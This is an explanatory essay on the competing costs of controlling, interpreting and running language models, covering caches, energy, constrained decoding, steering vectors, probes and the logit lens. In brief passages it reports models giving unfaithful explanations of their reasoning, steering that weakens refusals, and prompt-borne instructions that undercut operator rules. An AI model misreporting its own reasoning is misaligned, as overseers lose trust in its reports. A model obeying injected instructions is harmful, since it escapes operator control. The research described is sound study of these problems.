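# Controllability, Interpretability and Efficiency as Competing Goals in Deployed Language Models

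## What do control, interpretability and efficiency mean in a deployed language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt and produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until the reply is complete. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Deployment means running the finished model for people who will act on what it writes.

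Controllability means that a deployed model's output stays within set limits, interpretability means that people can find out why the model wrote what it wrote, and efficiency means that both come at an acceptable cost. An organisation that deploys a model usually wants all three. These goals compete because checks, explanations and the reply all use the same hardware, and because a change that serves one goal can disrupt something another depends on.

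### How a model produces text

Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the old one. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta with eight billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Within a layer, a step called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so the word "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to. A second step transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one.

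Methods of control and inspection apply at particular points in this chain. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, while a steering vector is a fixed direction added to them. Constrained decoding works at the end, where it blocks forbidden tokens before the sampling rule chooses a token.

Attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Recomputing them at each step would waste work, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one request as

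2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for key and value and the last for the bytes each number occupies. Llama 3 8B has eight key-value heads of 128 numbers, which makes about 131 kilobytes per token. That comes to 537 megabytes at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000, more than the 16 gigabytes of the weights themselves. Every simultaneous user needs a separate cache. At 32,000 tokens each, by the figures in *Stream2LLM* (2026), ten users of a model this size would fill about 40 gigabytes.

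### Where the cost arises

Arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip can read a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write a reply. During reading, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. During writing, called decode, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights and the whole cache from memory again for every token, and it uses each weight only once per fetch. A chip that moves two terabytes a second would need eight milliseconds to fetch the weights of Llama 3 8B, so a lone user could get at most 125 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. Providers batch requests so that one fetch of the weights serves many users, but the chip still has to fetch each user's cache separately.

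Users notice two delays. The time to the first token depends mostly on prefill when the prompt is long, and the time per token after that depends on decode. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a page of house rules, the software can keep the cache for that text and skip most of the prefill. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes this repeated prefill as the largest source of avoidable work in such workloads.

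The gap between input and output tokens is even larger for energy than for delay. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) measured two models of seven and eight billion weights on one graphics chip. With well-optimised software and a short prompt, an output token took about 850 times the energy of an input token. With a 112,000-token prompt, the ratio was still about 750. These tests ran one request at a time, so a busy commercial service would show a smaller gap. The ratio is consistent with *Towards Green AI* (2026), which found that reading the prompt used more energy than writing the output only in extreme cases, such as prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens with at most ten tokens of output.

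Long outputs also take more energy per token, because each new token enters the cache and adds to the energy needed for later ones. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for this to measurements of 13 models. They used it to calculate that an agentic request, in which the model works through a task in steps and carries a long history, takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one. Reusing stored prompt text reduces this to 4.8 times, but can't reduce it much further because the model must still read the long cache at every step.

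Prices move in the same direction, but much less steeply. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, puts GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists $8 and $40, with cached input at $0.20. A fast mode provides up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price.

Efficiency is the computation, memory, time, energy and money that a system uses for a given quality of output. Efficiency figures can be misleading if they ignore quality or use a badly chosen unit. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that a longer reply can lower the energy per token, by spreading fixed energy use over more tokens, while raising the total energy for the request. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues divide accuracy by the joules used per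 request. Longer reasoning improves this score only up to a point, after which accuracy keeps rising but energy use rises faster. At the ends of the range they tested, the score was as much as 3.14 times lower than at its peak.

Quality is the part of the efficiency ratio that is hard to measure. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that automatic scores that count words shared with a reference text penalise valid paraphrases. Even subtler scores can rank a wrong sentence that resembles the reference above a correct one, so a medical summary with one wrong dose might still score very well.

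### Controllability

Controllability is how reliably an operator can make a model's output meet stated requirements. Some requirements concern form, such as that a reply be a valid database record or stay under 200 words, and a program can check these exactly. Requirements on content, such as never naming a drug the patient did not take, depend on meaning, so a person or a second model usually has to judge them. If the model can use tools, the operator also has to control its actions. For example, the model may be allowed to draft an order but not send it, and the most reliable limit is often the permissions set in the surrounding software. A model can meet one kind of requirement and still fail another, as when a correctly formatted record contains an invented dose.

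The obvious measure of control is the share of outputs that meet the requirement, but we also need to measure the share of legitimate requests that the control interferes with. For example, Anthropic automatically routes many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and runs verification programmes for teams whose legitimate work this disrupts.

Controllability also depends on how exact the requirement is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested the same kind of instruction at three levels: express enthusiasm, express it through celebratory emphasis, and use the word "hooray". A grading model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on whether it showed the target, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The three scores were combined using the harmonic mean, so a very low score on one sharply reduced the total score. On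 Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, plain prompting stayed around 3.0 at every level. A simple steering vector fell from 2.76 at the loosest level to 0.07 at the strictest, and a trained one fell from 2.94 to 1.72. These are small models, but the result is a good reason to distrust any single figure for "controllability" that doesn't state the requirement tested.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is how well people can find out why a model produced an output, from its internal state or its structure. One approach is to explain a finished model's output afterwards, by highlighting influential words, tracing activations or asking the model. The other is to build a model whose structure people can read from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents such a model with eight billion weights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable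 NLP Systems*, warned that claims of readability by design need testing like any other claim. For example, researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

The same paper distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. This distinction matters for both routes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and another working out the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

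Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers use proxies. One is to delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the answer changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and score it as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

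If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they supply 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, which gives them a score of 30%. Across 18 models, explanations scored between 11% and 37%, so they carry information, but 5–15% of them misled every observer. In one test, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

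Prediction is only a proxy for faithfulness. Someone who believes that Claude adds by carrying the 1 will predict its sums correctly but be wrong about the mechanism. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since different proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. That seems the only workable standard for an operator, who also has to consider the labour involved. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the traced paths for a prompt of a few dozen words.

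### Two settings where errors are costly

A reliability-critical setting is a use in which a wrong, missing or late output can cause serious harm or loss. Such settings can have quite different requirements, even apart from any legal duties.

A hospital might use a language model to condense a patient's record into a page for the next doctor. The dangerous errors are an invented diagnosis and a missing allergy. The doctor can wait half a minute, and will want to trace each sentence to the note it came from. If the record is 20,000 tokens long and the summary 400, reading costs 16 cents and writing 1.6 cents at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. At the energy ratios that Ruf and Detyniecki measured on small models, writing the summary would take about sixteen times as much energy as reading the record. A hospital that rents a large model therefore saves money by trimming the input, though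 this could cause the summary to miss an allergy. If it instead runs a small model for a single user, it saves energy by shortening the summary.

A technician repairing a turbine with an offline tablet needs the assistant to give the exact torque value from the manual promptly, or admit that it has none. A page reference is enough explanation. Memory is the hard limit, because a tablet with 16 gigabytes cannot hold Llama 3 8B uncompressed, and no larger model is available to check the answers. The developer will probably store the weights in fewer bits (quantization). *SAFESHIELD* (2026) cautions that compression may alter a small model's safety behaviour, so the device needs its own safeguards even though it has little memory for them.

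### The Pareto frontier

The goals have different priorities in the two settings, so no single score can determine which design is best. An operator can still discard any design that is worse than another on all three goals. The figures below, for three versions of the hospital summariser, are invented.

| Design | Summaries that meet all rules | Explanation score | Cost per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
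| Guarded: a second model screens each summary | 99% | 15% | $200 |
| Traceable: each sentence links to a note | 96% | 35% | $260 |
| Repeated: the model writes three drafts and picks one | 95% | 12% | $420 |

The repeated design is worse than the traceable one in every column, so there is no reason to choose it on these measures. The guarded and traceable designs form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Choosing between them requires either a judgement about which goal matters more or a minimum standard for one of them. For example, only the guarded design is acceptable to a hospital that requires 98% compliance. The frontier also depends on which measures the table includes. If the repeated design were the fastest, adding a column for delay would put it on the frontier.

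Different kinds of efficiency can also conflict. *EfficientLLM* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 pairings of models and techniques, and every technique improved at least one measure while worsening another. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, reduced computation and raised accuracy but used 40% more memory.

A frontier describes the designs that people have tried so far, and a new design can move it. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) trained a model with 16 of its 3,072 activation dimensions reserved as labels for concepts. The model came to rely on the labels, so people could read them and also switch them to steer the model.

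### Two kinds of conflict

Some conflicts arise because the goals compete for the same limited resource, such as memory. Saving one list of activations per layer for later inspection takes about 262 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 8B, twice what the key-value cache takes, and leaves less memory for other users' conversations. More hardware or better engineering can ease this kind of conflict. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) cut the memory for activations by up to seven times against a baseline. The technician's tablet can't be given more hardware, so only better engineering would help there.

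In other cases, one method damages what another relies on. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, applied pairs of changes to the same model in 417 combinations. They corrected facts, removed hazardous knowledge or compressed the model, and varied the order. Compression often undid the corrections and hindered the removal. Whether it was better to compress or correct first depended on the methods used. A general knowledge test was a poor indicator of whether the earlier change was still in effect, so an operator has to test the combined system for each property separately.

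Steering vectors meant for a harmless purpose can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. More hardware does not repair this kind of damage, but a targeted fix sometimes can. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026) traces the harm to one separable component of the vector, which contributes little to the intended effect. Removing it restored the model's safety and weakened the steering only slightly.

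## What does it cost to make a model's output obey?

An operator can direct a model's output by putting instructions in the prompt, training the model further, blocking tokens during generation, or adding a steering vector to the model's activations. Training takes a lot of compute once and almost none per reply, while an instruction takes none to set up but uses space in every prompt. Only blocking tokens gives a strict guarantee, which covers the form of the output.

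### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction works because the model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text and developers have trained the model to follow a request with a fitting reply. Writing an instruction takes minutes. A 1,000-token page of house rules adds 0.8 cents to each request at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, or 0.02 cents if the provider has cached it. The same page takes up 131 megabytes of key-value cache in Llama 3 8B, though many users can share one copy.

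A model can fail to follow the instructions in its prompt. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked six open models for replies in JSON (a text format for data records), XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and only 56% of the replies were valid. The failure rate varies widely between models. When Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked for JSON answers to grade-school maths problems, a program could not read 23% of the replies from Llama 3 8B, against 0.03% from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Models also fail to follow instructions about wording. Xu and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to express a sentiment with a particular word, and it scored an average of 2.57 out of 4. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered the score to 2.37.

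If a program can check the requirement, the operator can reject bad replies and ask again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the operator pays for 1/p replies on average, which is 1.8 at a success rate of 56%. The real figure is probably higher, since a model that fails on a prompt will often fail on it again. Retrying doesn't help with requirements that no program can check. The rest of the prompt can also weaken an instruction, since a user can argue against it and a retrieved document may contain instructions of its own.

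An instruction can have side effects even when the model follows it. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that merely asking for structured output narrowed the range of answers models gave to questions with many valid answers. This hardly matters when there is one right answer, such as a torque value, but it would matter to someone who wants a list of possible diagnoses.

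### Further training

Training builds the desired behaviour into the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example replies and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns those replies a higher probability. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the new matrix is

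W' = W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adding BA into W before deployment leaves the model the same size as before, so the cost per token does not change.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback suits requirements that are easier to judge than to demonstrate. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, describe it as a control loop with human feedback as its signal. People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards replies with a high predicted reward. Most versions subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

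reward − β × log(new probability of the reply ÷ original probability).

A small β lets the preferences reshape the model more, with a greater risk to abilities that the feedback never tested.

Training makes unwanted outputs less likely but does not rule them out. A cleverly worded request can still elicit them, and later training can undo the effect. Each new rule also requires another training run, so training suits requirements that rarely change.

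The main dispute about side effects is whether training a model to obey makes it less capable, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that feedback training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public language tests, and that mixing some of the original training text back in reversed most of the loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found losses in small models but gains in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

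In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. The models became less accurate in maths and science, and training on blunt refusals did more damage than training on refusals preceded by reasoning about safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, reported that LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, without the loss of reasoning. They attribute this to LoRA making a small correction, which interferes less with the weights that reasoning depends on. Safety training can therefore damage reasoning, but how much depends on the method and the examples, and the damage can be close to zero. Customers of a commercial model usually can't measure the damage, because the provider sells only the safety-trained version.

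### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding needs a grammar, a formal set of rules for which strings are valid. A parser keeps track of the rules in force, such as a bracket that still needs closing. For every new token, the software goes through the same loop:

1. Update the parser's state with the token just written.
2. Find every token that could legally come next, and set the probability of all others to zero.
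3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they again add up to one.
4. Sample a token from the result.

Suppose the turbine technician's assistant is filling in a record and has reached the torque field. The grammar allows either a number or "null", which means a missing value in JSON. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Candidate token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
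|---|---|---|---|
| not (as in "not listed") | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| 45 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 54 | 0.15 | Yes | 0.30 |
| null | 0.05 | Yes | 0.10 |

The allowed tokens' probabilities add up to Z = 0.50, so masking doubles each one. The odds between 45 and 54 stay at two to one, because the grammar contains no information about turbines. Before masking, the model had a 55% chance of reporting that the manual gives no value. Afterwards it has a 90% chance of writing a number, which would rise to 100% if the grammar did not allow null. The record will load into the maintenance database without error even if the torque is wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models, calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema".

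A prompt explaining that null means "not listed" would help here, because most of the probability should then already be on null when the mask is applied. Lee and colleagues didn't test masks without a format description in the prompt, because that combination produced incoherent text.

The guarantee has limits even for form. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that an exact engine ensures that any completed output fits the grammar, but not that the output will be completed. A reply that reaches its token limit halfway through a record is still invalid. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, masking raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92% (96% for JSON and 81% for LaTeX).

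Masking also looks only one token ahead, so a legal token can lead to a point where every legal continuation is poor. Ideally, the system would sample from the model's own distribution over complete valid texts, but no practical method can do this exactly.

### How much time masking takes

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and checking each of them against the grammar at every step would be slow. XGrammar, a widely used engine, does most of these checks in advance. In any parser state, most tokens are always legal or always illegal, so the engine stores those results and, during generation, checks only the few tokens whose legality depends on earlier text.

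This works well when every request uses the same grammar. But an agent may use a different set of tools for each request, and each set needs its own grammar. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests that each drew 100 tools from a pool of 1,908. None of the complete grammars could be reused, but 80% of their parts could. Their engine stores these parts and computes many masks only when the model first needs them. It prepared tool-calling grammars in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than 1,000.

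Extra time per token offsets some of that saving. On about 11,000 JSON schemas, which describe a record's fields, the new techniques cut average preparation time from five seconds to 5.4 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 126 microseconds. This is a good trade for short replies. The processor computes the masks while the graphics chip runs the model, so users notice little of the delay. In full tool-calling tests, Li and colleagues measured a gap of at most 6% from unconstrained generation.

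Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a somewhat larger slowdown with vLLM, a common program for serving models. With eight requests at a time, a JSON constraint slowed Qwen3-8B from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama 3.1 8B from 1,121 to 1,063. Across all reported tests, the constrained models kept between 79% and 95% of their speed.

Programming languages have much more complex grammars than JSON. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) found that XGrammar-2 made generation take seven to nine times as long on one such grammar. Batching makes this worse, because every request must wait for the slowest mask. Compressing the set of tokens to check reduced the slowdown to about 1.3 times. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) presents a method that avoids repeated parsing and computes masks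 up to 700 times faster than the best earlier method on programming languages, and 30 times faster on JSON. These speedups apply only to computing the mask, which was already a small part of the total time for JSON.

A grammar can even save time when it permits only one continuation, such as a field name, because the software can supply that text itself. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) proposes such strings to the model, which can check several tokens in one pass. The planning takes only about 1% of each step. But the software may split the text into different tokens from those the model would have generated, which shifts the probabilities of what follows.

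### Do forced formats harm reasoning?

Models solve many problems better when they write out their working, so a format that restricts the writing might also make the answer worse. In 2024, Tam and colleagues tested this on five models by comparing free text with a format requested in the prompt and with JSON mode, a provider setting that forces valid JSON. Accuracy on reasoning tasks usually fell as the restrictions tightened. On grade-school maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75% in free text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also prescribed the fields. Accuracy on classification tasks often rose, probably because JSON mode narrowed the choice of answers.

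One large drop came from the order of the output fields. In a puzzle about the last letters of four names, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before reasoning. A schema that requires the reasoning field to come first prevents this.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software. He pointed out that the JSON-mode prompt for the letter puzzle told the model to use a tool, but neither described the tool nor mentioned JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with enforced structure than without it on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77% against 73% on the letter puzzle. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but Castillo (2024) reproduced it independently in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*.

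Castillo then ran the same tasks on GPT-4o mini and found a drop in scores that better prompts did not remove, so bad prompts explained much of the original finding but not all of it. In a task that requires tracking swapped objects, the model scored 95% in free text and 90% under an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 93% and 66%.

Neither side had cleanly separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues separated them in 2026 by running the same prompts with and without a mask. On their six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask reduced it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but the accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, fell by 59 points on competition maths when a mask enforced XML. It filled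 the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. It had no such trouble with JSON, perhaps because its developers had trained it for that format alone.

Verma's results suggest the opposite. On 200 of the grade-school problems, asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three open models by between +5.7 and −3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Verma also reports a faulty first run in which Qwen3-8B scored 27% in free text, instead of its usual 92%, because its reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer. It is easy to mistake errors like this for effects of the format.

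The strongest defence of masking comes from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*. They assume that the model has already finished its reasoning and that the grammar permits the correct answer, Y. At each step t, masking divides the probability of the next correct token by Zₜ, which is never more than one. For an answer of T tokens,

P(Y with mask) = P(Y without mask) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

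so the mask can only raise the probability of the correct answer or leave it unchanged. In the torque example, if null is correct, its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

The proof is sound, but it depends on what counts as correct. It treats "not listed" as a wrong answer because a program written to handle null can't read it. A technician would have accepted either reply, and by that standard the mask cut the chance of a correct answer from 55% to 10%. The proof also assumes that the reasoning is fixed. If the grammar covers the reasoning too, the mask can change it, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the mask could then make a correct answer more or less likely. The proof is therefore consistent with losses like the ones Verma measured.

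In tests on eleven open models, masking matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and expected format were the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that included information about the answer, such as its exact number of letters. A hospital could similarly restrict a drug field to names in the patient's record, but the dose could still be wrong, and a misspelling in the record could block the correct name.

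Most of the loss seems avoidable if the model reasons freely first and the mask covers only the final answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), models wrote an unconstrained draft and then produced the constrained answer from it. On the grade-school problems, the share of answers that were valid and correct rose from 15% to 39% for a model with one billion weights, and from 49% to 74% for one with 1.5 billion. When Lee and colleagues added a second pass for formatting, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, but token use roughly doubled. The method in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) needs only one pass, because the mask switches on when the model writes a trigger token. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens.

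None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, and results for newer commercial models suggest the problem is shrinking. The 59-point drop is still a good reason to test the exact combination of model and grammar.

### Steering vectors

To apply a steering vector, the software replaces each activation h at a chosen layer with

h' = h + αv,

where v is the direction of the desired behaviour and α sets the strength. The simplest way to find v is to collect some replies that show the behaviour and some that don't, run both sets through the model, and subtract the average activations:

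v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it).

If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), v would be (4, 0). The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share but keeps accidental differences, so if the enthusiastic examples are also longer, the vector will tend to make replies longer too.

Steering a model's output by adding a vector to its activations takes little money or computation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent in total to generate. Applying a vector in Llama 3 8B takes about 4,096 additions per token, compared with roughly 16 billion operations to run the model. However, the operator needs access to the activations, which most commercial providers don't offer. Steering also doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, and a harmless-looking vector can weaken its refusals.

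A larger α gives more control over the output but lowers its quality. Models such as Llama and Gemma rescale the activations to a standard size before each step of the next layer, so a large addition shrinks everything else. If h has length 100 and v has length one and is at right angles to h, the original content keeps a share of 100 ÷ √(100² + α²) after rescaling. That is 99.5% at α = 10, 71% at α = 100 and 32% at α = 300. The content that shrinks includes the user's question and the grammar of the sentence. Later layers also receive activations unlike any that occurred in training.

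In AxBench, increasing steering strength made replies less relevant to the instruction under every steering method. In the earlier of the two layers tested, even the target concept became weaker again beyond a certain strength. Xu and colleagues found that moderate strengths gave the best overall scores, because stronger steering made replies less fluent and made them follow the instruction less closely.

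### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench tested these methods on 500 concepts in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. For each concept, the models answered ten ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens, at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

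Xu and colleagues tested eight concepts at each of their three levels of detail in each of three areas: personality, sentiment and language features. The table gives averages over all the concepts each method was tested on. The two columns use different scales and tasks, so only the order of the methods can be compared between them.

| Method | AxBench, both models (0–2) | Xu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B (0–4) |
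|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no worked examples | 0.89 | 3.10 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.62 | not tested |
| Best trained steering vector | 0.54 | 2.56 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 1.98 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 | not tested |
| No steering | not reported | 0.81 |

Prompting came first in both, and in AxBench its lead grew with model size. The fifth row uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature can serve as a steering vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these features scored too low in AxBench because they were poorly chosen and labelled. With better selection, the features came close to LoRA, which would still leave them well behind prompting.

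AxBench also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. A direction trained for detection ranked a passage with the concept above one without it 94% of the time, but scored only 0.10 when used to steer the model's output. A direction that shows what a model is representing may therefore be nearly useless for changing what it writes.

The trained steering vector did beat the best prompt when the task was to express a personality trait in a certain manner, scoring 3.48 to 3.27 on Gemma 2 9B. Steering probably does so much worse on exact phrases because a fixed vector pushes every token in the same direction, while an exact phrase has to appear once, in the right place.

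Both comparisons tested small models on single requests and used other language models as judges. Neither included users who tried to get the model to ignore its instructions. A vector might have an advantage with such users, since nothing they type can remove it, but the scores above provide no evidence either way.

For the hospital summariser, an operator could combine several of these methods. The operator can use a grammar to require every sentence to link to a note, and can instruct the model to make each sentence agree with its note. Neither method checks that they agree, so the doctor or a second model that screens the output has to.

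## What does it cost to read a running model's internal state?

A second model that screens the output has to process the whole text again, although the first model has already computed activations for it. Reading those activations directly can take almost no computation or several hours of a researcher's time, depending on the method. The table gives rough compute estimates for Llama 3 8B, calculated from its dimensions. Running the model itself takes about 16 billion operations per token.

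| Method | Extra operations | What needs training | Extra storage | Use on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | 8,000 per token | A small classifier, on labelled examples | 8 kilobytes | Every token |
| Logit lens on one layer | 1 billion per token | Nothing | None | A few layers, or a sample of requests |
| Sparse autoencoder on one layer, with 128,000 features | 1 billion per token | A dictionary of features, on a large body of text | 1 gigabyte | Chosen moments, such as before an action |
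| Circuit tracing | Hundreds of full runs per prompt | Often a dictionary for every layer | Many gigabytes | None |

Like steering, all four methods need access to the activations, so a hospital that rents a commercial model usually depends on whatever monitoring the provider runs. The developer of the technician's tablet works with an open model and can use any of the four methods that the hardware can run.

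### Probes

A probe estimates how likely it is that a text has some property, such as being a request for help with a cyberattack. It takes the activations h and computes

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry in h. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Then b shifts the total, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82.

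To train a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for texts with the property and low for the rest. The model's own weights don't change. When the probe is used, the model has already computed h, so the probe adds one multiplication and one addition per entry of h. Even a probe that reads all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B would add less than 0.002% to the model's computation.

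A high probe reading shows that the activations resemble those of the positive examples, but not that the model uses the property when it generates text. In AxBench, for example, the direction that best detected a concept was nearly useless for steering. The probe may also have learned something that accompanies the property. A probe for harmful content may flag chemistry homework if every harmful training example mentions chemicals.

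### The logit lens

Normally, only the last layer's activations go through the output matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens puts an earlier layer's activations through the same matrix:

scores = W × normalised h.

The tokens with the highest scores at a layer are the ones the model would predict if it stopped there. In an example from Llama 3.1 70B, Desai and colleagues found no clear candidate in the first layers, but a single, nearly certain token in the last three of the 80 layers.

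The logit lens needs no training, but it multiplies a layer's internal state by the unembedding matrix W, which has a row for each of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Reading all 32 layers of the 8B model this way would take about 34 billion operations per token, twice the work of running the model.

Earlier software made this much slower than it had to be. The baseline that Desai and colleagues rebuilt for comparison runs the text through the model again for each layer, and it ran at 0.6 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B with four graphics chips. Their system saves the activations during a single run, then applies W to them all in one batch. It reached 20 to 25 tokens a second, up to 41 times the baseline's speed, and needed up to seven times less memory for activations. For a 1,500-token reply from the 70B model, saving one list of activations per layer and token takes 1.97 gigabytes.

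The baseline was so inefficient that the readings still add overhead after a 41-fold gain. In Verma's tests on a different setup, Llama 3.1 8B produced about 140 tokens a second per request without readings. The batch also runs only after the reply is complete, so an operator can use the readings to investigate a bad reply but not to stop it.

The readings can also be misleading, because earlier layers represent information somewhat differently from the last layer. A later method, the tuned lens, corrects for this with a trained linear map for each layer. Anthropic's Jacobian lens instead builds its map by measuring how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) give preliminary evidence that a refined version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The refined lens still uses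 one map per layer, so applying it takes no more compute.

### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at single neurons seems an obvious way to read a model, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes neurons as poor units of interpretation and recommends sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites h as a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

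f = φ(W₁h + b₁), h ≈ W₂f + b₂.

The function φ sets weak features to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits the number of active features. Another language model then usually labels each feature from the texts that activate it most. Encoding one layer takes about as many operations as one logit-lens reading, but someone has to train the dictionary first, though public dictionaries exist for some open models.

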